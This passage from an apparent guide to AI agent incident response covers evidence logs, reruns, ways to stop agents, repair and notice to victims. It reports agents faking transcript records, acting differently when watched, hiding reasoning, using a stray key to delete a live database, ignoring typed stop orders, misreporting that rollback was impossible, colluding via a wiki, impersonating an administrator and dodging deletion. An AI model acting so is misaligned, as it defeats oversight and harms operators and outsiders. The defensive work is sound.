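After noticing a problem, the team has to reconstruct what the agent did. No settled standard exists for this, and NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work. Meghnagi and colleagues propose keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. CoSAI's longer list includes the time of each action and the model version. The table draws on both lists and adds approvals, which show whether a person agreed to an action. Who holds each record depends on the product and the contract.

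| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it | How it can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether somebody asked for the action | Operator | Staff edit the agent's standing instructions and keep no old copy |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted and how much its output varies | Developer and operator | The developer replaces the version, sometimes without notice |
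| Memory | What the agent carried over from earlier tasks | Operator or the agent's supplier | The agent overwrites it, perhaps in the next task |
| Retrieved content | Whether a document contained hidden instructions | Operator, or the owner of an outside website | The owner edits or removes the page, possibly within minutes |
| Outputs and written reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | Developer, often with only a summary for the operator | The session ends, or the developer's storage period runs out |
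| Tool calls and results | What the agent did and what came back | Operator and the owner of each connected service | New entries overwrite a busy log within hours or days |
| Credentials used | Which account acted and what it could reach | Operator and outside services | Temporary credentials expire, and a shared account hides who used it |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and to what | Operator, often in chat or email | Messages delete themselves, and people forget what they saw |

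CoSAI advises deciding at the design stage which records to keep. It also recommends making forensic copies before containment, but an agent that is still doing damage can do more while the copies are being made. The simplest solution is to copy every record, as the agent works, to storage that the agent can't alter. Responders can then stop the agent at once without losing much evidence.

Investigators also need to be able to link the records, because an agent may start three sub-agents that together use a dozen services, each with its own log. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, which attaches a task's unique identifier to every step so that an investigator can follow the whole chain. They also recommend working out what the agent *could* have reached, including the documents it could open and the systems that rely on its output. For the accounts agent, that would include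 the software that sends payment instructions to the bank.

When two records disagree, the one the agent could not alter is normally better evidence. If the agent's transcript shows an address correction but the supplier database's own log shows a new account number, responders should believe the database log. In July, some of OpenAI's agents faked records in their own transcripts.

Operators can't keep every record indefinitely, because prompts often contain personal and confidential data. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls, retention limits and masking of sensitive details where feasible. Scheduled deletion can destroy evidence of an incident that nobody has noticed yet, so the operator needs a quick way to suspend it when an incident is discovered.

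A team may also need an AI model to read the records, since a long task can produce more text than people can get through. Hugging Face found that commercial models refused this work. CoSAI also warns that attackers can target analysis tools that use AI. An invoice with hidden instructions is still dangerous when a model reads it as evidence, so the analysis model should run in isolation and without access to live systems.

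### Why a rerun may not reproduce the action

A language model produces its output in small pieces, usually choosing each one partly at random from several likely candidates. A different early choice can lead to a different tool call and result, and after a few steps the agent may be doing something else entirely. CoSAI notes that a model generally won't repeat its output exactly, even with the same input and instructions, so investigators need the original output. The agent's environment will also have changed, since the supplier records are different now and a web page may be gone.

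Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on replay, meaning reconstructing events from the logs. Replay can show that the agent changed 60 account numbers and what it had read beforehand, but not whether it would have made those changes without one particular invoice.

Repeated trials can help responders work out what caused an agent's action. Suppose the agent emailed the supplier list to an outside address, and responders suspect that hidden instructions in an invoice caused it. In an isolated copy of the agent's environment with fake tools, they run the agent from its saved state 50 times with the invoice and 50 times without it. If it sends the email in 30 runs with the invoice and none without, the invoice is very probably the cause. If it sends the email twice in each set, the invoice probably made little difference, and the agent sometimes does this unprompted.

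AISI's replays of its July test used a similar method. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack cut its attacks from all 25 samples to three of 25, a drop too large to plausibly be chance. The exact attack rate under that instruction is much less certain, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

A short series of clean reruns is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent behaves well 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and an agent with a 1% failure rate that does the task 100 times a day would still fail about once a day. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found that models sometimes changed their performance depending on whether they were being monitored.

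Reruns also show what a model tends to do under given conditions, but an investigator wants to know why it did something on one particular occasion. If the saved state is missing a crucial web page, even rerunning the model many times can fail to reveal the cause.

### The agent's own account

When responders ask an agent why it took an action, the model writes a new explanation after the event, based on whatever record it has available. A fresh session has no memory of the action unless the software supplies one, but the model can still produce a fluent explanation. Responders can ask the same question in several separate sessions, and if the explanations differ, none of them is strong evidence of why the agent acted.

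The agent's answers can still be useful leads. It may correctly list the files it created, the jobs it scheduled and the sub-agents it started, and staff can check each item against the logs. But they shouldn't assume the list is complete or take the agent's claim that it has undone the changes as proof.

Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence. If the accounts agent wrote that it would split the invoice to stay below the approval limit, and then made two payments of $9,000, the text and the payments support each other. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote their plans openly in their reasoning. If a transcript shows no sign of a plan, that is much weaker evidence that the agent had none.

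An agent's written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of what it did. 凤凰网 reports that AISI's study found GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This result doesn't show how often models leave things out without being asked.

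AISI had expected some of this. In May it published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews and covered both monitoring and incident investigation. The December study concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than its researchers had anticipated.

A model computes large sets of numbers as it runs, and researchers can train tools to translate some of this internal activity into text. Developers are working on this as a source of evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The translation can be wrong, so relying on it alone would be risky.

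For now, an investigator should probably treat a translation of this kind as another lead to check against the logs. An operator that rents a model normally can't see its internal activity and would have to ask the developer for it. The developer may be able to recompute most of that activity later by running the saved text through the same version of the model, since this involves no new random choices. This works only if the operator kept the full text and the developer kept the model.

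## Stopping an agent and returning to service

A duty analyst could suspend the accounts agent by pausing it in its software, disabling its account or switching off its server. None of these would stop the six o'clock payment run, because a separate program sends the payments and will use the 60 changed bank details even if the agent has stopped. Responders therefore need to know what keeps running after each way of stopping an agent.

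### Five ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it stops | What it can leave running | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The next step in its task | A tool call already under way, sub-agents with their own sessions, scheduled jobs, all credentials, queued payments | Very little, though short-lived records keep expiring during a long pause |
| Withdraw its permissions | New actions on any service that checks the credential | The agent itself, tokens that stay valid until they expire, jobs under other accounts, queued payments | The record of what the account could reach, if staff delete the account when they could have disabled it |
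| Cut its network access | Contact with other systems | Work on its own machine, sub-agents elsewhere, jobs it set up on outside services, queued payments | Logs that can no longer reach central storage |
| End its processes | The agent and any sub-agents on that machine | Everything it started elsewhere, its credentials, queued payments, and any software that restarts it automatically | Working memory, temporary files and text that nobody has saved |
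| Shut down the whole service | The agent and everything else on the service, including people's work | Jobs on outside services and the credentials for them, payments that a bank has accepted, scheduled jobs that start again with the service | Memory and temporary files on every machine involved |

Pausing an agent is quick and loses almost nothing, but the agent's secrets still work, and anything that resumes it or runs under its account can use them. *How do security teams respond*, from NHIMG, a publisher that specialises in the identities of software and AI agents, recommends also removing any access the agent could use.

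Withdrawing an agent's permissions is probably the most useful single step, though it can take effect late. Some services check whether a token has expired but not whether the operator has cancelled it, so a cancelled one-hour token may keep working until it expires.

Most operators rent a model that runs on the developer's servers. For them, cutting the agent's network access usually stops the agent, because its scaffolding can't reach the model. But a command the agent has already started on its own machine, such as one that deletes a folder, will still finish running.

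Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells cyber-risk software, says containment takes minutes. Its steps are to revoke the agent's tokens, freeze the software that coordinates agents, cut outbound traffic and make the agent's document store read-only. That speed is plausible for a team that already has a list of everything the agent can reach, but other teams will have to make the list during the incident. A playbook from AI Investigations (2026) suggests compiling it from configuration files, the pages where users granted access and people's memories, and then verifying it, because operators "routinely underestimate what they granted".

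### The order of steps

For an agent like the one in accounts, this order makes sense:

1. Pause the agent, along with the software that starts its sub-agents.
2. Withdraw all its credentials together and end its open sessions.
3. Hold queued payments and turn off any jobs it scheduled.
4. Cut its network access, but keep the route that carries its logs.
5. Copy its memory and temporary files, then end its processes.
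6. Shut down the whole service if the earlier steps fail, or if nobody can list what the agent can reach.

The order can change with the deadline. The analyst can leave the third step, holding the payments, for a few minutes if the payment run is two hours away, but should do it first if the run is two minutes away. The first two steps are best combined in a single control that the analyst can use immediately.

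Pausing an agent comes before withdrawing its credentials because an agent that is still running may look for another way in when it loses access. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, encountered a credential that didn't match. Founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how the agent looked for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database.

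The October guidance lists evidence collection before shutdown, and Hale summarises the two practices as a sequence. This order probably doesn't mean responders should let an agent keep running while they copy files, because NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to apply all ten practices throughout an incident.

Older advice sometimes favours waiting. The common mistakes listed in Security Magazine's summary of a joint government advisory include failing to preserve logs and acting too early, because an intruder who notices may change tactics. But if nobody instructed the agent to act, stopping it alerts no intruder, and an operator that continuously copies the agent's records loses little evidence by stopping it at once. Responders who suspect an attacker should still stop the agent, but they might delay visible changes to other systems until they know more.

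None of the six steps needs the agent to cooperate. An agent may keep running after a typed instruction to stop, because the model processes the instruction as more text. Crane describes a case from December 2025 involving Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Cursor's staff acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced its planning mode.

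Like the monitor and the logs, the stop control has to be out of the agent's reach. If it is a setting in a file the agent can edit, or depends on an account whose password the agent can read, the agent could disable it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up, before an incident, ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. They also recommend a policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically.

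Asking an agent to finish cleanly may still be worthwhile when it is halfway through moving a database. The request needs a short time limit, after which the operator's software stops the agent anyway. Operators need a separate plan for when all their controls fail.

### Japan's AI Incident Response System

Stopping too much is also a risk, and one of the main concerns in the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), a conceptual framework in Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). An organisation adds AI-IRS to its existing incident response plan and assesses the observability and controllability of each AI system. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) defines observability as how well people can see the system's state, the basis for its decisions and its data flows, and controllability as how well they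 can halt or change its behaviour. Observability supports detection and analysis, and controllability supports containment and recovery.

Conventional containment isolates a device, a server or an account. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that choosing what to isolate in an AI system is hard because the model, its data and outside services depend closely on one another. Responders who can't tell which part failed tend to shut down everything. The institute proposes letting staff switch off each outside connection, each module and each write to an agent's memory separately. Staff could then block the accounts agent from editing bank details while it continued to match invoices. The institute also recommends an isolated control interface, with higher privileges than the AI system, that keeps working when the system misbehaves.

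In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a production-planning agent reads a report with hidden instructions and tries to ship goods in the middle of the night. In the bad version, nobody notices until the shipment has gone, the company never finds the cause, and managers return to older, human-operated systems. In the good version, software blocks only the unauthorised shipment and everything else continues.

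Blocking only the faulty part requires knowing which part that is, and responders often won't know in the first hour. A narrow block may also fail if the agent keeps finding new routes, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The institute supports its framework with illustrations but no test results, so it is unclear how well such fine-grained controls would work in practice.

For most operators, suspending the whole agent is probably the right first step. Responders can leave the rest of the accounts software running and restore the agent's functions one at a time as they rule each out as the source of the problem. Blocking only one kind of action makes sense when the alert concerns only that kind and staff have tested the block beforehand.

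### The cost of stopping too soon or too late

Whether to stop an agent on a doubtful alert depends on how often such alerts are real, what an unnecessary stop costs, and how much harm a real incident would do while someone checked. In the example of the company with 50 agents, the monitor raises 109 alerts a day, nine of them real. Checking an alert takes 30 minutes, and a real incident does $200 of harm a minute, or $6,000 during the check. Suspending an agent unnecessarily costs $400 in lost work, blocking only the type of action that raised the alert costs $50, and shutting down the whole payments system costs $20,000.

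| Response to every alert | Cost of 100 false alarms | Harm from 9 real incidents during the check | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | $0 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Block that type of action | $5,000 | $0 if the block holds | $5,000 |
| Suspend the agent | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Shut down the payments system | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

Suspending the agent is cheaper than checking first, even though more than 90% of the suspensions are unnecessary. In general, stopping at once is better when the chance that the alert is real exceeds *S* / (*S* + *H*), where *S* is the cost of an unnecessary stop and *H* is the extra harm from waiting. This threshold is about 6% ($400 / $6,400) for suspending the agent and 77% for shutting down the payments system. If a worse monitor raised 1,000 false alarms a day, suspending the agent every time would cost $400,000 a day, and checking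 first would be better.

The figures also partly support the Japanese institute's warning. A narrow block disrupts operations so much less than a full suspension that it remains the better choice unless about 65% of the harm would get around it. Operators can also reduce the disruption from a full suspension by making it easy for an agent to resume where it left off. NHIMG similarly recommends tiers of containment over a single response to everything, and warns that containment tends to fail when staff have to wait for ticket approval.

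Averages can mislead when the possible loss is very large. Harm may also speed up, which a flat rate of $200 a minute would not account for. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, on how an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

Some agent actions happen too fast for a person to stop them in time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that allegedly deleted an average of about 466 files a second. At that rate, an analyst who took 30 seconds to react would lose about 14,000 files. The operator has to block or delay mass deletion before it starts, and keep copies of the files in case that fails.

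### Which actions staff can undo

US and allied cybersecurity agencies gave similar advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (30 April 2026, according to NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*). They said organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to enterprises*.

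After stopping an agent, staff can sort its actions into three groups. They can reverse some by restoring the earlier state, such as when the agent changed bank details and the database log still holds the old ones. They can only compensate for others. If the company has paid the wrong account, it can pay the supplier and ask the bank to recall the first payment, but the supplier still gets the money late. Staff can neither reverse nor compensate for the rest. If the agent has emailed the supplier list to a stranger, the company can warn the suppliers and ask the stranger to delete the list, but it can't make the information secret again.

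An action can move between these groups. The changed bank details can be fully reversed until six o'clock, but after that some of the damage may be permanent. Staff should therefore start with whatever is about to become harder to undo, even if other repairs would be quicker.

Deletion is a useful test because it looks permanent but can often be reversed. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. In one well-known early case, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. Vanlightly, an engineer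 who writes about such failures, says Lemkin used the rollback that the agent had ruled out.

Replit's chief executive said the company had since introduced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code. The separation matters most because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

The PocketOS deletion nine months later is better documented because both the customer and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts, which agree on the main events. The agent ran in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was doing a routine task in a test environment. It found a PocketOS key that Crane had created to manage web addresses. The key also allowed the agent to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which it did with one request in nine seconds.

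Crane says that Railway's keys could not be restricted, so any key gave full access. But Abdelwahab writes in Railway's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower keys existed but the process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. In both accounts, an agent found a key that had far more power than the customer knew.

The volume's backups were stored in the same volume and seemed to have been lost too. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of who these people were. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but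 were still being billed, and Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix.

On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disaster recovery, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists the loss of all backups and significant data loss, which matches what people knew that weekend more closely than the final outcome.

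The deletion turned out to be reversible, but PocketOS had to work for three days as if it were permanent. Its customers needed bookings on Saturday, so a full recovery on Monday came too late for them. The company presumably then had to merge two sets of records, because its customers had kept working from the old copy. Operators should therefore test a restoration to find out how long it takes as well as whether it is possible.

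Railway has since made every deletion wait 48 hours before it becomes final. Previously, the delay applied to deletions made in its dashboard but not to direct requests from software. Abdelwahab describes the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". It's a good rule for operators too, though 48 hours is too short to cover a weekend. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and Crane noticed within minutes. If the agent had deleted something less conspicuous, the deletion would have become final on Sunday, before most staff came back to work.

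A delay on deletion also doesn't help if an agent overwrites good data with bad, but version history does, as long as the agent can't delete it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes how William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages in November 2026 and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

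There may be no surviving copy to restore, in which case the team has to redo months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

Someone other than the agent should always do the repairs. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Abdelwahab notes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse. Staff should also change only what the repair requires. To fix 60 bank details, they can restore those fields from the log and leave the rest of the database alone, so that they don't erase a week of legitimate work. They can then confirm the restored details by phoning a few of the suppliers, using numbers from a source that the agent couldn't edit.

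### Keeping essential work going without the agent

While the agent is off, staff have to pay suppliers by hand. Suppose the agent processes 400 invoices a day and three clerks can process 180, at 60 each. The backlog then grows by 220 invoices a day and reaches 1,100 after five working days. If the business owner has decided in advance which invoices come first, such as overdue bills and those from small suppliers who need the cash, the clerks can probably keep the most important payments going for some time. Without those priorities, they will process invoices in whatever order they find them.

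People can only take over if they still know how to do the work and have the access to do it. A company that gave its clerks' jobs to the agent two years ago may no longer have anyone with the knowledge or the access. The easiest way to prepare is to have staff process real invoices by hand for a day every few months. Keeping a copy of essential information that people can read without the main system also helps. If PocketOS's customers had automatically received a list of the next few days' bookings each evening, they could have handed over cars on Saturday without the database.

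Another fallback is simpler software. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends fallback modes for AI systems that look up documents, so that the service can continue without the lookup if the lookup causes an incident. An accounts department could similarly fall back on a fixed rule that pays any invoice under $500 that exactly matches an order. The rule would handle fewer invoices than the agent, but it would do the same thing every time.

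Many functions may depend on a single model supplier. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that AI can become a new single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure stops everything. For example, a company might use the same model for its accounts agent, its customer service agent and the software that monitors them. If the model turns out to have caused the accounts agent's behaviour, the company may have to stop all three at once and lose its monitoring during the incident. All three would also stop if the supplier had an outage or suspended the company's account.

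The operator should list which functions depend on which model, including the models inside products it buys, because products from different companies may use the same developer's model. The monitor and the tools for investigating incidents are good candidates for a model from a second developer, because they have to keep working when the first developer's model is the problem.

The institute suggests switching immediately to an older version or another model as one way to contain an incident. This can work well if staff have already tried the replacement on the same task. Otherwise, they would be giving an untried agent the old one's permissions during an emergency. The replacement should start by drafting payments for a person to approve. It should also have its own credentials so that investigators can tell its actions from those of the agent it replaced. Maintaining a second model for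 every function would be expensive, and a slower manual process is enough for many functions.

### Tests before restart

OpenAI repaired a server and restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next morning. The October guidance lists verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume as a separate practice. For the accounts agent, the tests might be as follows.

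| Test | How to pass it | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Old access no longer works | Every credential on the list fails when staff try it | Security team |
| Nothing is still running | Staff find no leftover sub-agents, scheduled jobs or queued payments, and no activity under the agent's accounts | Security team |
| The data is right | Restored records match a source that the agent couldn't change, such as bank statements | Business owner |
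| The cause can't do the same harm again | Investigators have found and fixed the cause, or new limits would make a repeat harmless | Security lead |
| The new limits hold | A scripted attempt at the same action fails and raises an alert | Someone outside the team that runs the agent |
| The stop works | The duty analyst pauses the running agent and removes its access within the agreed time | Duty analyst |
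| The fallback is ready | Clerks can take the work back the same day | Business owner |

The second test is the easiest to get wrong. Johnson reports that the October guidance asks organisations that test AI models to search inside and outside their own systems for unauthorised communication and ways an agent could persist. A day without activity is little evidence that nothing remains, because the agent may have scheduled a job for the end of the month. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, in which staff discard the agent's machine after a task and start the next task on a clean one. This removes anything the agent left on the machine, but not a job it set up on someone else's service.

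A scripted attempt tests the limit without relying on the model, so one run can show whether the limit works, which many clean reruns of the agent could not. For example, a script can try to pay one supplier $9,000 twice in a week to see whether the payment software refuses the second payment. Staff should still run the agent on copies of old work to see how it behaves, but the limit is necessary even if the agent does well.

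If investigators never find the cause, the agent can still resume tasks where it couldn't do much harm. The accounts agent might spend its first week back only matching invoices and drafting payments for a clerk to approve. If that goes well, it could pay invoices of up to $500, and later up to $10,000 again. Any new attempt to get around a limit should suspend it automatically and send it back to the first stage.

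The security lead signs off on the restart. The business owner signs to confirm that the data is right, the fallback is ready and the company still needs the agent. Whoever ran the scripted attempt signs for its result. After a serious incident, the chief AI officer or another executive should sign as well. Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Executives therefore need a short written account of what went wrong, what remains unexplained and what the agent could still do. Executive involvement applies to planned pauses and restarts, not to emergency stops.

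The approval should name the model version, the permissions and the limits that staff tested. If the developer replaces the model or the business owner asks for wider access, the approval lapses and staff repeat the relevant tests.

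## Telling the people and organisations affected

Restoring 60 bank details repairs the company's records, but it doesn't help a supplier whose payment has already gone to an old account. That supplier is an affected party, meaning a person or organisation outside the operator whose systems, data, money or interests were affected by the agent's action. The company knows who its suppliers are and can phone them, but an agent with internet access can affect people the operator has never heard of.

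### Why affected parties are hard to find

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board while they worked on timed web-search tasks. Four independent researchers reported this on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, a 25-year-old site with only 20 edits in the previous decade. Its volunteers had no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI had no reason to hold their contact details. In a case like this, the agents' operator has to find the affected parties in its activity logs and then work out who is behind each web address, which may belong to a hosting company with thousands of customers.

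The people running the site could see the damage but not who was causing it. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), but those addresses identify only the cloud provider, not its customer. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes the researchers' finding that agents also posed as one of the site's administrators by swapping a letter in the account name for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. A volunteer who found that account would reasonably suspect a person with a grudge.

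Other victims may not realise that software is involved. In AISI's July test, which Schneier (2026) discusses in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the open-source maintainer was dealing with people an agent had invented. Victims who believe they face a criminal have no reason to call the operator. They will go to the police or hire investigators, as Hugging Face did in July.

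### What the October guidance asks for

One of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is coordinating with affected parties, and another is sharing information publicly. The agencies also ask operators to set up channels to receive reports and information from affected third parties, and to include reporting in incident drills.

The guidance doesn't require organisations to contain an incident before notifying those affected, since its practices apply throughout an incident. NSA's press release about the guidance describes organisations that can recognise, triage and contain an incident "and then report" on it. Taken literally, that would delay notice until after containment, which is too late for a victim whose systems the agent can still reach.

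Existing reporting channels may not suit these victims. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* covers reports of technical flaws in its products, which go into a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It excludes model behaviour and sends people with safety concerns elsewhere. The exclusion makes sense for a catalogue of software flaws, but a volunteer whose wiki is filling up with strange pages can't be expected to know whether to report a technical flaw or a safety concern. A single address for all reports, with staff to sort them, would work better.

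The form should ask only for what an outsider is likely to have, such as times, account names, source addresses and saved copies. Staff can then search the agents' records for those times. Somebody should also send a fake report every few months to check that it reaches the security team.

Large organisations can draw attention to a problem even without a good reporting channel. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself and that OpenAI apparently learned of it from outside the company. The volunteers behind a nearly dormant wiki would probably find it much harder to get an answer.

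### Early notice or confirmed facts

Early notice gives the affected party time to reset a stolen password, save logs before they expire and look for anything the agent left behind. It can also stop the party from pursuing the wrong attacker and dismissing an employee whose account the agent had used. The party can do all this without knowing why the agent acted, as long as it knows, for example, that an agent used a particular account between 02:10 and 04:30.

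But the operator's information may be wrong. An operator that relied only on a transcript with faked records, like some of those in July, could warn a company about a break-in that never happened. Lawyers may also worry that a hasty notice will be used in court as an admission, and liability insurance often forbids a company to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

Care is also needed when an agent got in through an unfixed flaw in widely used software, because anyone who receives the details could leak them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in other organisations' software, lists circumstances that can justify disclosure, including permission from the vendor, credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and a vendor who is unlikely to act. A break-in by the operator's own agent arguably counts as evidence that the flaw is already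 being used. Even so, the operator can tell a victim which account to lock without describing the flaw, and send the details to the vendor.

The formula for stopping an agent on a doubtful alert also works for notices. Suppose a false alarm costs the recipient $2,000 in staff time, while a week's delay in a real case costs it $50,000. A warning is worthwhile if the chance that the case is real is above about 4% ($2,000 / $52,000). The operator will probably wait for much stronger evidence, because the recipient bears the cost of the delay and the notice may lead to a lawsuit. The operator should therefore set deadlines for notices before an incident. It should also spend an hour comparing the transcript with network logs before sending anything, since people who get several false warnings stop reading them.

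### A notice in four stages

An operator can notify those affected early if it separates what they need to know now from what investigators will learn later. The deadlines below are suggestions, and the law may set shorter ones.

| Stage | When | What it should contain | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Within 24 hours of evidence that points to a particular organisation, or within two hours if the agent may still have access | Who the operator is and how to confirm it; that an AI agent was involved; times, accounts and addresses; whether the agent has stopped; what to do now, including saving logs; what is still unknown; a number that somebody always answers; the time of the next update | Cause and fault |
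| Evidence | Within three days of the warning | Each action that touched the recipient; data the agent copied and where it went; credentials it found; accounts, files or jobs it left behind; corrections to the warning | The model's written reasoning, if staff still have to remove other people's data |
| Explanation | Within 30 days, then monthly until the investigation ends | The cause as far as anyone knows; what the operator has changed and tested; how long it will keep the records; how to claim costs | Details of a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed |
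| Public account | When affected parties have had time to protect themselves, or at once if the operator can't identify them all | Dates; the number and kinds of organisations affected; signs that others can look for in their own logs; what has changed; where to send reports | Names of affected parties that haven't agreed to publication |

The warning should say that it is preliminary and give only facts the operator has observed, so it doesn't have to accept or deny fault. If the alarm proves false, the operator withdraws the warning at the evidence stage and explains the mistake. Some lawyers will still object, because a list of times and accounts can be used in court. But an operator that stays silent may look worse if the incident comes out anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two researchers found the agents' posts by searching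 the open web.

Individual warnings aren't always practical. If an agent has left one comment on each of 5,000 forums, a public statement should come first, with direct warnings only to the sites where the agent did more than leave a comment.

### The German wiki as a test

Agents first managed to write to DseWiki on 24 May, and their activity jumped on 16 June. mobiFlip's *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (2026) reports that the agents at times created about 400 pages a day, while an administrator deleted about 100. If each deletion took a minute, the administrator was doing more than an hour and a half of unpaid work a day while the backlog grew by about 300 pages. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

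Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from some activity on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the message board and intervened. Moderators were already deleting pages in June, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed until late August. The visits make the researchers' account more likely, but they don't show who at OpenAI knew, or how much. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), says only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before September and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

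OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published and 76 days after the first visits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces its explanation. OpenAI had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in publications such as the documents that accompany new models. It considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already shared. It had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in promptly because it handled that as a security incident.

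This may explain why OpenAI made no public announcement, but not why it wouldn't contact the moderators, who needed to know whichever category OpenAI used. The statement doesn't mention notifying them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer the claim about executives.

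If the staff who visited on 21 June understood what they were seeing, the four-stage notice would have required a warning by 22 June. This would have been too late to prevent most of the clean-up, but the moderators would have learned that the false administrator was an agent and that agents had also tried to exploit weaknesses in the site. They could have saved their records too. A few deleted pages are now unrecoverable because the agents used several sites, some of which kept only longer edits. OpenAI could have warned other affected sites, such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia, at the same time.

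The case also shows that the trigger for notice should be an agent acting on an outsider's system in a way its mandate didn't allow, whether or not it broke in. Most of the agents' posts on DseWiki didn't require a break-in, because anyone may edit it, but according to the researchers, the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this view in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* and argues that companies shouldn't be allowed to decide whether to disclose such events. Public pressure in late June might have led OpenAI to pause its tests. But some staff already knew about the other message board inside the company, and OpenAI still restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The researchers also think that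 a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face. A private notice to the wiki's moderators would probably have made no difference to that attack, so Von Arx's argument mainly supports giving a public account.

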